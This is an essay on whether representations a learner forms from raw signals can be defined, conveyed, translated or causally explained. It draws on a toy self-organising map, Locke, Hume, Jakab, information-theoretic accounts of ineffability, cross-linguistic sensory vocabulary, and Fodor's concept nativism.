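# Whether representations a learner forms from raw signals can be explained in other terms

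## What the question asks, and four things "explain" can mean

Philosophers of mind, psychologists and computer scientists share an old problem about how far anyone can explain a concept to someone who lacks it. A person who does not know the word "bachelor" can learn it from the phrase "unmarried man". This method seems to fail for the look of red or the smell of coffee. John Locke held in the late seventeenth century that "simple ideas" like these cannot be defined. The problem now also extends to any system that has to sort its inputs for itself, including robots and neural networks. Such a system starts with unlabeled signals and has no earlier concepts to help it draw its first distinctions among them. The question is whether anyone can explain those first distinctions in terms other than the system's own.

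Much of the disagreement comes from the verb "explain". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that English speakers explain the meaning of a word, how to bake a pie and why they made a decision, while theories of scientific explanation deal only with why things happen. Someone who says that red cannot be explained could be denying any of several things. These are easier to tell apart in a learner small enough for an engineer to inspect completely.

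### A learner with six units

As an invented example, a machine has a light sensor with three channels, each of which gives a number from 0 to 1. An engineer knows that the channels pick up roughly red, green and blue light, but the machine receives only three numbers in a fixed order. The numbers go to a self-organising classifier with six units, which sorts its inputs into groups that were not specified in advance. After training, unit 4 responds to readings near (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), which a person would see as red light. The rest of the machine is a controller that runs a pair of wheels. It receives only the label "unit 4", which it can distinguish from other labels such as "unit 3". Suppose it has come to stop the wheels whenever it receives "unit 4".

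The classifier is a Kohonen map, or self-organising map, which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen developed in the early 1980s. Honkela, in *Description of Kohonen's Self-Organizing Map* (1998), trains one with 77 units on the red, green and blue values of named colours, so the six-unit machine is a shrunken relative of his example. Each unit holds one weight per channel, which makes its weights a point in the same space as the readings. Training repeats a single step. The classifier compares the incoming reading with the weights of every unit, finds the nearest unit (the "winner"), and shifts the winner and its neighbours some way towards the reading. Kohonen and Honkela (2007), in *Kohonen network*, give the rule for the size of the shift, which in a shorter notation is

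$$\Delta w_i = a\,h_i\,(r - w_i)$$

Here $r$ is the current reading, $w_i$ are the weights of unit $i$, $\Delta w_i$ is the change the step makes to them, and $a$ is the learning rate. The factor $h_i$ is 1 for the winner and decreases with a unit's distance from the winner in the array.

The six units are arranged in a row. At one step early in training, the reading is (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), the learning rate is 0.2, and $h$ is 0.5 for the winner's immediate neighbours and 0 for units further away.

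| Unit | Weights before | Squared distance from the reading | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.99 | unchanged |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.86 | unchanged |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.36 | (0.54, 0.56, 0.28) |
| 4 | (0.7, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.12 | (0.74, 0.36, 0.26) |
| 5 | (0.6, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.54 | (0.63, 0.47, 0.64) |
| 6 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.65 | unchanged |

Unit 4 wins, so each of its weights moves a fifth of the way to the reading, and the weights of units 3 and 5 move a tenth of the way. The learning rate and the size of the neighbourhood both shrink during training until, as *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (2025) describes, the weights stabilise. By then each unit is usually a weighted average of the readings around it, and units close together in the row have similar weights.

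No teacher supplied right answers, but the engineer chose the number of units, their arrangement and the measure of distance. Kohonen and Honkela warn that the scale of each input dimension affects the map, and that there is no simple rule for choosing the best scale when the inputs are of different kinds. Chance also affects training, through the starting weights and the order of the readings, so in a second machine of the same design the unit that responds to red light might be unit 2.

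A label can also stay the same while what it corresponds to changes. *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* describes a ring-shaped Kohonen map whose learning rate was fixed at 0.25, so it never stopped learning. If the six-unit machine worked that way, a new lamp could shift unit 4 towards orange over a few hundred readings, and the controller would still receive "unit 4".

### Primitive for the learner, complicated for the engineer

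A *learner*, broadly defined, is any system, animal or machine, that changes its internal states in response to input so as to predict, classify or act better. In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) use a narrower, mathematical definition, in which a learner is a function that takes a set of observations and returns an encoding of a concept. One kind of encoding is a program that outputs 1 for inputs that belong to the concept and 0 for all others. For unit 4, the program would check whether that unit's weights are the nearest to the reading.

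*Raw signal* is input that reaches the learner without labels or any statement of what it stands for. The three numbers from the sensor are raw signal, even though an engineer chose the sensor. A *representation* is an internal state that the learner uses to stand for something, such as a kind of input or a feature of the world. Unit 4's activity counts as a representation because the controller acts on it. It is harder to say exactly what the activity stands for, which could be a certain mix of light, red surfaces, or the one red lamp in the room where the machine trained. Achille and Soatto raise the same difficulty about a finite set of photographs that a person has labelled "kitchen", which could just as well illustrate "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff".

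"Concept" is a looser word. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to use it for internal representations, logicians for sets of real and possible objects and functions over them, and philosophers of mind for several other things, including abilities to discriminate. The psychologists' usage fits a question about what goes on inside a learner, and under it unit 4 is a concept, though a very poor one.

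A *primitive representation* is one that is not built, in the learner's own system of concepts, from other concepts it has. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, say that primitive concepts lack structure and the rest are complex. A primitive representation can still have physical parts. Unit 4 has three stored weights, a circuit that computes distances, and the transistors under both. An engineer can read the weights off a screen, but none of these parts is a concept that the machine has, and the controller gets no signal from any of them. Similarly, the word "red" has three letters, but none of them stands for a part of the colour.

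By contrast, a representation that the controller might build for itself, such as "unit 4 straight after unit 1", is complex in the relevant sense, because "unit 4" and "unit 1" are both labels that the controller already uses.

Primitiveness therefore belongs to a representation's place in a particular system, and rewiring can move it. Suppose the engineer adds a cable that carries the three channel readings to the controller, along with enough arithmetic to compare them with the stored weights. The controller could now work out for itself when unit 4 should respond, and "unit 4" would have a definition in its terms. The three channel readings would then be the primitives. A further cable might break those down too, but the supply of cables runs out somewhere. (Why real learners so often lack access to their own codes is a separate matter, with its own literature.)

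### Four requests

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts philosophers who think an explanation must cite real processes with others who think it is something one person does for another. That division is useful but too coarse for unit 4, because someone who asks for an explanation of the unit could be asking for at least four different things.

**Definition** means stating a representation's content by combining other concepts. According to the entry *Classical Theory of Concepts*, the classical theory holds that every concept has a definition in simpler terms, except perhaps some primitive ones. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people must grasp some concepts without definitions, because otherwise the definitions would go on forever. Geometry textbooks likewise leave terms such as "point" and "line" undefined.

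The controller has five other labels with which to define "unit 4". The best it could manage is "none of the other five", and that does hold on exactly the right occasions, since one unit always wins. But the same recipe would define unit 3 by way of unit 4, and the whole set would go round in a circle. The engineer does much better, with "any reading closer to unit 4's weights than to the weights of any other unit". Her definition is exact and does not run in a circle. It uses numbers and distances, which the controller lacks. So whether unit 4 has a definition depends on whose concepts the definition may use. (One can also doubt whether a rule that picks out the right readings states the *content* of the machine's representation, and philosophers do dispute that step.)

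**Conveyance** means giving someone who lacks the representation a description that causes them to acquire it. A correct definition may not do this. Suppose a third machine trained in a room with no red light, so all six of its units settled on blues and greens. Even an accurate message about unit 4 would not give this machine a unit for red light, because the controller that receives the message cannot change the classifier's weights. An engineer with direct access to the classifier could give it one by setting a unit's weights to 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1.

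The three numbers are a description, but the engineer entered them by a route that bypasses anything the machine could treat as a message. Someone who thinks conveyance has to work through the receiver's understanding will say that she modified the machine without conveying anything to it. Shining red light at the machine for long enough would have the same effect if its learning rate were above zero, but that is exposure and involves no description. The engineer can use the weights of all six units to sort readings by hand exactly as the classifier does. Some philosophers would say that she now has the representation, and others that she only knows a great deal about it.

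**Translation** pairs one learner's representation with another's that plays the same role. It can be very easy for two machines that trained in ordinary light. If we hold a red lamp in front of both, and the first outputs "unit 4" and the second "unit 2", we can record the pair in a table. We don't need to look inside either machine, define either label, or know how either classifier got its weights.

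Achille and Soatto reserve the word "explanation" for something close to this, matching the encodings of different learners through a shared dictionary. They add that two agents can share a symbol without attaching it to the same concept. For example, the second machine's unit 2 might also respond to an orange light that the first machine assigns to unit 3, and nobody would notice until someone tried an orange lamp. A machine with only two units might have nothing that corresponds to unit 4.

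Once a table of this kind exists, learners can exchange statements about relations even if their internal signals have little in common. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) gives the example of a rectangle having four right angles. Different machines may have quite different internal signals for "rectangle" and "right angle", but each has tied the words to its own signals, so they can all express the relation in the same sentence.

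**A causal account** says how a representation arises, what it responds to and what it does. The person who gives it does not have to share the representation. A list of unit 4's final weights is not a causal account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining how it came to look that way. The engineer can give a causal account of unit 4. She has the starting weights, the order of the readings and the update rule, so she can replay the whole history step by step. She also knows which readings activate unit 4 and that its label stops the wheels. She can replay a particular run without a general theory of what sort of map will form. Predicting that is harder, and Kohonen and Honkela say that only the one-dimensional case has a complete mathematical analysis.

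The engineer can do all this even if nothing in her own head corresponds to unit 4. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist, gives another example in his slides *What Kind of Virtual Machine Is Capable of Human Consciousness?* (2004). He says a biologist can describe in English what a dancing bee communicates to other bees, but cannot express it in English. If Sloman is right about bees, a causal account can succeed where translation fails, which is the reverse of what happens with the two sealed boxes.

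### What hangs on the difference

Arguments about consciousness often begin from the claim that nobody can describe red to a person who has never seen it. A six-unit classifier can at least imitate this difficulty in defining or conveying a term, and nobody doubts that the classifier is purely physical. The claim that no causal account of seeing red is possible is much stronger and needs its own argument. *The meta-problem and the transfer of knowledge between theories of consciousness* (2019) reports a relevant proposal by Sloman and the philosopher Ron Chrisley. In their view, a concept that a self-organising system applies to its own internal states gets its meaning only from its relations to the system's other concepts, which in turn derive from the system's history. Such a machine could use "red" privately, for features of its own states, or publicly, for a visible property of surfaces.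 Studying unit 4 cannot settle whether human colour experience works this way, since nobody has reason to think the unit experiences anything.

With artificial systems, the difficulty tends to be the reverse. Engineers can read every weight in a neural network they have built and record how training changed it, so they have the raw material for a causal account. But they often lack a pairing between the network's internal states and any human concept. Achille and Soatto hold that a learner may encode a concept, and even understand it in their technical sense, without being able to communicate it, because many different encodings can represent the same concept and outsiders generally have no access to them. Even with access, an inspector who wants to know whether a bank's network has a representation of forged signatures needs a translation, and a complete printout of the weights does not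 contain one in a form she can read.

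## Why some representations resist definition and description

In the six-unit machine, the label "unit 4" has no parts, so the controller cannot break it down into named parts. The label also covers a region of readings, so a message containing only the label does not specify which reading arrived.

People who say they cannot put something into words may have one of two difficulties in mind. The look of red seems to have no parts to mention, while a stranger's face has too many details to describe them all. A longer description would help with the face, but it is much less clear that it would help with red.

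### Locke on simple ideas

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book III, chapter 4), John Locke argues that words for simple ideas cannot be defined. An "idea", for Locke, is roughly whatever a mind has before it when it perceives or thinks, and a simple idea, such as a colour, a taste, light or motion, contains no other ideas. To define a word, he says, is to make its meaning known through several other words that are not synonyms for it. Each of those words stands for an idea, and the listener combines these ideas to arrive at the one the speaker meant. "Unmarried man" defines "bachelor" in this way. Locke argues that this method fails for a simple idea because combining several ideas never produces one without parts.

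Locke supports this with the familiar regress argument. Definitions cannot go on forever, so some words must get their meaning in another way, and he thinks they get it from experience.

The regress argument implies only that some words go undefined, unless the definitions run in a circle. It does not imply that "red" is one of those words, and a geometer has some freedom to choose which terms to leave undefined. To show that "red" is one of them, Locke needs the argument about parts, which rests on his own observation that he finds no parts in red when he attends to it.

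Some philosophers had defined motion as passage from one place to another, but Locke replies that "passage" is just another word for motion. The followers of Descartes explained light as many little globules that strike the back of the eye. Locke is willing to suppose that this is true, but he says a person who had never seen light would learn from it only about small balls hitting something. Similarly, he says, someone could know the exact shape and movement of a blade without getting any idea of the pain it causes. In the terms of the previous section, Locke grants the causal account but denies that it achieves conveyance.

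His best-known example is a studious blind man who had worked hard, with the help of books and friends, to understand the names of colours. One day the man announced that he now knew what scarlet was. When a friend asked him to explain, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

The blind man's answer is partly right, although Locke tells the story as one of complete failure. *Differential Ineffability and the Senses* (Levinson and Majid, 2014) reviews evidence that people match sensations from different senses along shared scales such as intensity and brightness. For example, they tend to match light colours with high notes. The blind man's comparison puts scarlet towards the strong end of a scale that he and his friend both have. A vivid yellow would also be there, so the comparison cannot single out scarlet.

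Locke contrasts scarlet with the rainbow. He thinks that someone who had seen all the colours but never a rainbow could understand the word perfectly from an account of its shape, its size and the order of its bands. The same account would do nothing for the blind man. So the success of a description depends on what the listener already has, as well as on whether the thing described has parts. (Locke assumes that experience can supply a simple idea to a mind that lacked it. Whether this could count as learning became a problem in its own right for the philosopher Jerry Fodor.)

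### The missing shade of blue

David Hume agreed with Locke that simple ideas come from experience, but also described an apparent exception. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* and *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, he holds that every simple idea copies an earlier "impression", such as a sensation. He then imagines a man who has had normal sight for thirty years and has seen every colour except one shade of blue. Someone shows him all the other shades of blue, arranged from deepest to lightest. Hume says the man will notice a blank where the shade is missing, because the step between its two neighbours is larger than the other steps.

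Hume expects nearly everyone to agree that the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination. He admits that this breaks his rule, but he moves on because he considers the case too unusual to matter. The philosopher H. A. Prichard called this dismissal "effrontery". Alexander Broadie, a historian of Scottish philosophy, pointed out that the exception is not rare, since the same reasoning applies to missing shades of every other colour and to missing sounds, tastes and smells.

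Hume's own view prevents us from rescuing the rule by treating a shade of blue as a complex idea. In a note added to the *Treatise*, he says that blue and green are different simple ideas, yet resemble each other more than blue and scarlet do, without any shared part that accounts for the resemblance. If he is right, an idea can resemble some ideas more than others even though it has no parts. Robert Fogelin defends Hume along these lines, arguing that colours belong to a highly organised space and that filling a gap in it is quite different from producing an isolated idea out of nothing.

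Suppose the shades differ only in lightness, and the man has seen the ones at 10, 20, 30, 50 and 60. Every step is 10 except the one from 30 to 50, so he can work out that a shade is missing at 40. The phrase "the shade midway between these two" then identifies exactly one shade without mentioning any parts of it. Locke concluded that something without parts can't be defined because he assumed that every definition lists parts. Hume's example suggests that a definition can also identify something by its position relative to other things.

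The man might work out the number 40 and still be unable to picture the shade that belongs there. Hume relies on what his readers will find plausible rather than on an experiment. William Edward Morris has suggested that the mind might mix neighbouring shades as a painter mixes paint. But it is not obvious that minds can do this, and a mind that could might also mix colours that are far apart, which would be a much larger exception to Hume's rule. Hume also treats the shades as separate items, but if colour varies continuously, most people have probably missed many exact shades without noticing any blanks.

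The method works only if the man has shades on both sides of the gap and some idea of how far apart they are. The controller in the six-unit machine has no such idea. It can tell "unit 3" from "unit 4", but it can't find out that unit 4 is closer to unit 3 than to unit 6. Locke's blind man has no colours to put on either side of scarlet. An ordering may let someone fill a small gap in a sense that already works, but that is no reason to think it could supply the whole sense.

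### Jakab's conditions and a reply

The philosopher Zoltan Jakab tried to state exactly when words can produce an experience in a listener. Metzinger and Walde set out his conditions and then criticise them in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Jakab calls them ineffable because someone who has never had an experience cannot come to have it just by understanding a description of it.

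His modern explanation resembles Locke's. He thinks many sensory states only indicate that something is present, as a dashboard warning light does, without mapping that thing's structure. Language can convey structure, so it has nothing to convey when a state has none.

Jakab counts an experience as structured only if it has constituents, each of which the person can notice within the experience and can also have as a full experience without the rest. On his view, orange qualifies because people notice red and yellow in it and can see each of them separately. Pure red does not qualify because, although people can tell its hue from its brightness and its saturation (the strength of the colour), nobody can see a hue that has no brightness. Jakab also classes yellow, green, blue, black and white as elementary, along with red.

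A listener can construct an experience from a description, according to Jakab, only under these conditions:

- The experience has constituents in the sense just given. A listener can recall an elementary experience as a whole, through a learned association, but cannot build it.
- The listener knows the constituents and has labels for them. "Imagine a blue triangle" works only for someone who has tied "blue" and "triangle" to the right experiences. Having once seen blue is not enough.
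- The sense in question has had its training. A person who was born blind and has just gained sight cannot yet perceive complex scenes, and cannot imagine them either.

Jakab's conditions give sensible results for the earlier cases. A sighted listener can construct the rainbow, and a listener who knows red and yellow can construct orange. The blind man cannot construct scarlet, since he has neither the constituents nor a trained visual system. For Hume's missing shade, the result depends on whether the shade is a mixture, a distinction Hume did not draw. If a pale blue counts as a mixture of blue and white, Hume's man has both constituents and can build it. But if the missing shade were pure blue, he could not build it, however many neighbouring shades he had seen.

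Metzinger and Walde agree with Jakab that descriptions do not produce the experiences they describe, but they reject his explanation that experiences such as red and yellow lack structure. They argue that even if red and yellow were each made of two further experiences, the problem would remain. Either those four experiences have no structure, in which case Jakab must call them ineffable, or they have constituents of their own and the same question recurs. No finite number of steps reaches an experience that words can fully express. Metzinger and Walde conclude that missing structure cannot be the cause. If red had structure, words could express the structure but would still leave out the experience.

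This is a new application of Locke's regress, and it is less damaging than it looks. Jakab already requires the listener to know the constituents. A defender can say that orange is expressible to someone who has seen red and yellow, and that no experience is ever expressible in any other way. The regress does show that no experience is expressible to a listener who knows none of its constituents at any level, which is what Locke said about the rainbow and the blind man.

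Metzinger and Walde's second objection is empirical. If a single colour evenly fills a person's entire visual field (psychologists call this a *Ganzfeld*, German for "whole field"), the colour fades and typically vanishes within three to six minutes. After three minutes, about 80 per cent of the reports they cite describe a field with no colour, and the rest mention only a faint trace. People compare the field to fog or smoke. In one experiment, 5 of 16 observers stopped having any visual experience for a time, and one reported not seeing even blackness. The colour probably fades because the visual system responds to change. Small eye movements normally keep changing the light that falls on each part of the retina, but in an even field that light stays the same.

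Metzinger and Walde take this as evidence that no colour meets Jakab's second requirement, that it can stand alone. They hold that a colour is an aspect of a larger scene and could not exist separately. This is good evidence against a strong reading of the requirement, on which a person could experience red and nothing else, but much less so against a weaker reading, on which a person can see red without also seeing yellow. Jakab needs only the weaker reading to treat orange as a mixture. Observers in a Ganzfeld also see the colour for a while before it fades.

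Metzinger and Walde's third objection concerns memory rather than missing parts. They draw on the philosopher Diana Raffman, who argued that people can distinguish many shades side by side but cannot recognise most of them later. The exceptions are pure red, yellow, green and blue. If Raffman is right, almost no exact shade can have a reliable label, because nobody could tell when to use it again. Jakab's requirement of labels would then fail for most shades, including those that are plainly mixtures.

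### More detail than words can carry

*Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) centres its theory on that kind of loss. It describes the state of a brain at one moment as a long list of numbers, one for each neuron's activity. As activity changes, the state moves through the space of all possible lists. Some states are *attractors*, which means that activity starting anywhere in the region around them settles towards them and stays there until a strong enough input or disturbance pushes it out. Similarly, in a landscape with several hollows, a ball released anywhere on the sides of one hollow rolls to the bottom, and its final position does not show where it started.

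Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a small artificial network that David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained. The network received brief positive or negative pulses on three channels and had to keep outputting the sign of the last pulse on each channel. Three signs can combine in eight ways, and Sussillo and Barak found that the trained network had formed eight attractors, one for each combination, which served as its memory.

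There is evidence of something similar in animals. Brice Bathellier and colleagues recorded small groups of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice, and found that each group had only one to three distinct response patterns, with abrupt jumps between them. A simple classifier given only which patterns had occurred identified the sound 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent when given the full activity. The patterns kept nearly all the information that mattered for telling these sounds apart, even though they left out a lot of detail.

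The theory needs a measure of how much detail goes missing, and Ji and colleagues take theirs from information theory. The *entropy* of a state is the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, that it takes to specify which state has occurred:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of state $x$. With $N$ equally likely states, the formula reduces to $\log_2 N$. *Conditional entropy*, $H(X\mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty about the state that remains after learning the report $Y$. It equals the entropy of the state minus the information that the state and report share. Ji and colleagues call the entropy of a conscious state its richness, and they identify its ineffability with its conditional entropy given the report.

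To see how the quantities behave, suppose a brain can be in any of 1,024 equally likely states, so its entropy is 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The states settle into 64 attractors, with 16 states to each. The speaker has eight words, and each word covers eight attractors. The listener hears poorly and confuses the words in pairs.

| Stage | Alternatives still distinct | Original states in each | Bits kept | Bits lost |
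|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original state | 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Attractor | 64 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| One-word report | 8 | 128 | 3 | 7 |
| What the listener makes out | 4 | 256 | 2 | 8 |

The report carries 3 of the 10 bits. A perfect listener who hears one word still has 128 equally likely states to choose from, and $\log_2 128 = 7$. The listener in the table has 256 to choose from, so the loss is 8 bits.

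The speaker can recover some of this loss by saying more. Two words give 8 × 8 = 64 combinations, enough to name every attractor if speaker and listener have agreed on a code. The loss then falls to 4 bits, provided the listener hears the words correctly. A third word doesn't reduce it further, because the part of the brain that produces speech has access only to the attractor. Ji and colleagues prove in general that a report always loses at least as much of the experience as the attractor does. If the speech system received the original state directly, four words would be more than enough, since they can combine in 4,096 ways.

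Ji and colleagues note that a text of $n$ characters, drawn from an alphabet of 256, carries at most $8n$ bits. A 1,000-character description can therefore hold at most 8,000 bits, while the state of a brain depends on up to roughly 100 billion neurons. They don't measure how much information is lost in describing any actual experience, and they leave open which brain states are conscious. The strength of their theory is that it treats ineffability as a matter of degree and explains it without appealing to anything non-physical.

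The theory also fits a classic experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. He showed people a grid of characters very briefly. They could report about four characters but said they had seen more. When Sperling cued any one row after the grid had disappeared, they could usually report that row, but not the others afterwards. Ji and colleagues suggest that an early sensory state held the entire grid, while the attractor in working memory held one row, a rough summary of the rest, and an estimate of how much the summary had left out. This would explain how people can truthfully say they saw more than they can report.

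### The listener's share

Conditional entropy is a poor measure for communication between people. Ji and colleagues imagine that when Alice thinks and talks about tennis, Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven. An observer could predict Alice's thought from Bob's, so the conditional entropy is low even though Bob has not understood her. They therefore prefer *Kolmogorov complexity* for this case. The complexity of a state $s$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and $K(s\mid m)$ is the length of the shortest such program when it can use the message $m$ as input.

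With this measure they derive a limit on how much a listener might miss. In simplified notation, with $A$ for Alice and $B$ for Bob, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[K(s\mid m, p_B)] \;\le\; H_A(S\mid m) + K(p_A\mid p_B) + c$$

The left side is the average amount of information needed, beyond Alice's message and a description of Bob's brain, to reconstruct her experience. The first term on the right is the loss that remains even for someone who knows how Alice's brain works. The second measures how hard it is to get from a description of Bob's brain to one of hers. Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probability distributions over their brain states, and $c$ is a constant. If Bob has been blind from birth and Alice is describing red, the second term may be very large. Ji and colleagues suggest that this term also helps explain what is missing for Mary, the colour scientist in a thought experiment who has never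 seen colour.

The inequality only sets an upper limit on the loss, so a large difference between two brains allows a large loss but does not require one. However, if Bob would need far more information than Alice's own loss accounts for, their brains must differ a great deal. The inequality is consistent with the blind listener's failure, but it does not prove that he must fail.

A second gap between the measure and conveyance is that a listener can have a complete specification of Alice's state without being in that state. For any state that a finite string of bits can specify, some finite program outputs that string, so Ji and colleagues say that our experiences are describable in principle, even to a listener who starts with no information. They recognise the gap themselves, and write that knowing how a brain should respond is different from being able to respond in that way. A message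 could therefore reduce the loss of information to zero and still leave Locke's blind man unable to experience colour.

### What languages leave unsaid

Both causes discussed so far would affect speakers of any language. But some things that are hard to say in English are easy to say in other languages. *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions* quotes the linguist Charles Hockett, who thought that languages differ less in what people can say than in what is relatively easy to say.

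Levinson and Majid distinguish *weak* ineffability, where a particular language at a particular time cannot express a sensation, from *strong* ineffability, where no language can. They also distinguish coding a sensation from conveying it indirectly. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no clear colour terms beyond white, red and black. To describe something as blue, a speaker might say that its surface looks like the shallow sea over sand. The listener has to guess how shallow the sea is, and might think the speaker means texture. Blue is therefore weakly ineffable in Yélî Dnye, even though speakers can convey it with some uncertainty. English speakers are in a similar position with smells. "Stinky" and "fragrant" mostly express like or dislike, and "smells like a rose" names a source.

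Languages differ a lot in how many words they have for colours and smells. Levinson and Majid report a range of two to fifteen basic colour terms, and of one to a dozen or more abstract smell words. In 2014 they could not say whether some senses are harder to talk about in every language, because most of the evidence came from English speakers.

Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world’s languages*, supplied much of the missing evidence. They asked 313 people, who between them used 20 languages including three sign languages, to name colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. (Deaf signers did not do the sounds.) This produced 44,091 descriptions. For each item the team measured how far the speakers of a language agreed on a name, with an index that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

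$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{R} \frac{n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The index $D$ is the chance that two descriptions picked at random are the same. $N$ is the number of descriptions, $R$ is the number of different ones, and $n_i$ is the number of people who gave description $i$. If six of ten people call a colour chip "green" and four call it "blue", $D$ is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 0.47. It would be 1 if all ten agreed and 0 if no two did.

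Western writers since Aristotle have tended to rank sight above the other senses, and many have assumed that language follows the same order. A study of 20 languages tested the order of sight, sound, touch, taste and smell, and none of the languages matched it, though English came closest. The study found 13 different rankings of the senses. In Malay, shape was the easiest to describe and smell the hardest, while the reverse was true in Umpila, an Australian language.

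There were fewer different rankings than chance would produce, and smell came last overall. Some differences in scores correlated with ways of life. The average score for smell was 0.31 among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 among other communities. For shapes, it was 0.51 where people made patterned pottery and 0.20 where they did not. Communities with specialist musicians agreed more about sounds, scoring 0.27 against 0.11 for those without. These correlations come from only 20 languages, and the team tested many cultural practices but found a reliable link for just a handful. Still, the reversal between Malay and Umpila would be very hard to explain if the senses determined how well people can talk about them.

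The index measures agreement among people who have all had the same sensation, not whether a word could produce that sensation in someone who had never had it. The distinction matters for smell, where naming can lag far behind perception. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of research on children's development, cites a finding that children can name only 15 per cent of hazardous smells but correctly identify 79 per cent. The review suggests that English offers them few chances to learn smell words. If so, the gap is at least partly due to the vocabulary and how it is taught.

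Faces may be a case of strong ineffability. Levinson and Majid point out that if a vocabulary for recognising faces were easy to invent, police forces and art historians would have done so long ago. They offer two explanations. The part of the mind that recognises faces may pass on only its result, so people can say whose face it is but not how they know. Or people may have access to the details but lack words precise enough to describe them, since words mostly name types and no ordinary word means "a nose that projects for a third of its length beyond the forehead". Levinson and Majid regard the matter as open, but note that if the first explanation is right, a skilled artist would be as bad at drawing a face from memory as at describing it.

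### What each cause prevents

One way to find out why a description fails is to add to it. A witness who spends another hour with a police artist can usually improve the portrait, so at least some of the trouble was missing detail. Another hour spent describing red would add associations (warmth, blood, alarm) and its place among the other colours. This would help a listener who has seen orange and purple, and Ji and colleagues are right to count such associations as part of what makes an experience of red rich. But a listener who has never seen any colour would just get more comparisons like the one between red and the sound of a trumpet.

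A representation with too much detail therefore can't be reported both briefly and completely, and some of its details may be impossible to report at all because activity settles into attractors. Broad types can still be defined exactly, and speakers can show a photograph or point when words fall short. A representation without parts can't be defined by assembling it from pieces within the learner's own concepts. It can still be defined by its position, if the learner's concepts have an order, or in someone else's concepts, as in the engineer's definition of unit 4. But whether a speaker can convey it depends on what the listener can already sense.

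Representations that resist definition or description can still be translated, because pairing two labels doesn't require naming parts or giving a full description. It is also still possible to explain what causes them, and Locke was willing to accept such an explanation for light.

New vocabulary can reduce the loss of detail, but it has a limited effect on missing parts. Majid and colleagues note that the Jahai, hunter-gatherers in the rainforest of the Malay Peninsula, find smells as easy to express as colours. An English speaker who learned their smell words could say things that English leaves vague. She would probably have to learn them by smelling the things that the Jahai apply them to, which a person born without a sense of smell could not do.

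## Whether a learner can acquire a concept its old concepts cannot express

Locke thought that experience could give a mind a simple idea it had lacked. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted this but denied that the mind *learns* the idea. In 1975 he argued that nobody can learn a primitive concept, and by 2008 he was arguing that nobody can learn any concept. Most of his colleagues thought the conclusion absurd but have found it harder to agree on which step of his argument is wrong, as Laurence and Margolis acknowledged in *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002).

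### Fodor's argument

In a classic psychology experiment, people look at coloured shapes and try to work out what an invented word means. *Are Sensory Concepts Learned by "Abstraction" from Experience?* (Sundström 2018) uses the word "flurg". A participant is told that a green triangle and a green square are both flurg. The square rules out "triangular" as the meaning, and the triangle rules out "red and triangular", but "green or triangular" fits both examples so far.

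If she settles on that answer, she has certainly learned something. But she could already think about things that are green or triangular, or she could not have considered the hypothesis. Fodor concluded that people in such experiments find out which of their existing concepts fits the evidence. He called this "belief fixation", and he thought psychologists had mistaken it for concept learning. His argument has three premises:

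1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts she already has.
3. No combination of other concepts is equivalent to a primitive concept, so any hypothesis that captures it has to use the concept itself.

A child who learned the concept of green in this way would have to confirm that it applies to green things. She could not have that thought without the concept of green, so she would need the concept before she could learn it.

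Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare the result to programming in Python. Writing a program in Python doesn't enable the language to express anything it couldn't express before. The same is true of neural networks, because training only chooses among settings of the weights that the network's design allowed from the start.

So far the argument covers only primitive concepts. In 1981 Fodor added that nearly all concepts with a one-word name are primitive, because attempts to define ordinary words in simpler terms had repeatedly failed. This implied that people do not learn the concepts of a horse, an umbrella or a carburettor. Fodor wrote that he was not convinced himself.

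Fodor later decided that he did not need this extra premise. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), a symposium transcript, records his revised argument. To learn the concept of a bachelor, someone must confirm that it is the concept of an unmarried man, which requires thinking about the property of being an unmarried man. Fodor held that anyone who can think about that property already has the concept of a bachelor. If he is right, having a definition does not make a concept learnable.

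### What triggering is supposed to explain

People are not born thinking about carburettors, so Fodor needed to explain how they could acquire such concepts without learning them. He pointed out that a surgeon's implant, a pill or a blow to the head might in principle give someone a new concept. None of these would be learning, because none would give the person evidence about what the concept applies to.

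Fodor's main alternative in 1981 was triggering, the view that a creature's biology fixes in advance which primitive concepts it can have and which experiences will trigger them. Seeing red things triggers the concept of red, much as seeing a moving object soon after hatching can fix a duckling's attachment. Fodor called such concepts innate even though nobody can use them until the right experience occurs. At other times he used "innate" more narrowly, and at the symposium he said that an unlearned concept need not be innate.

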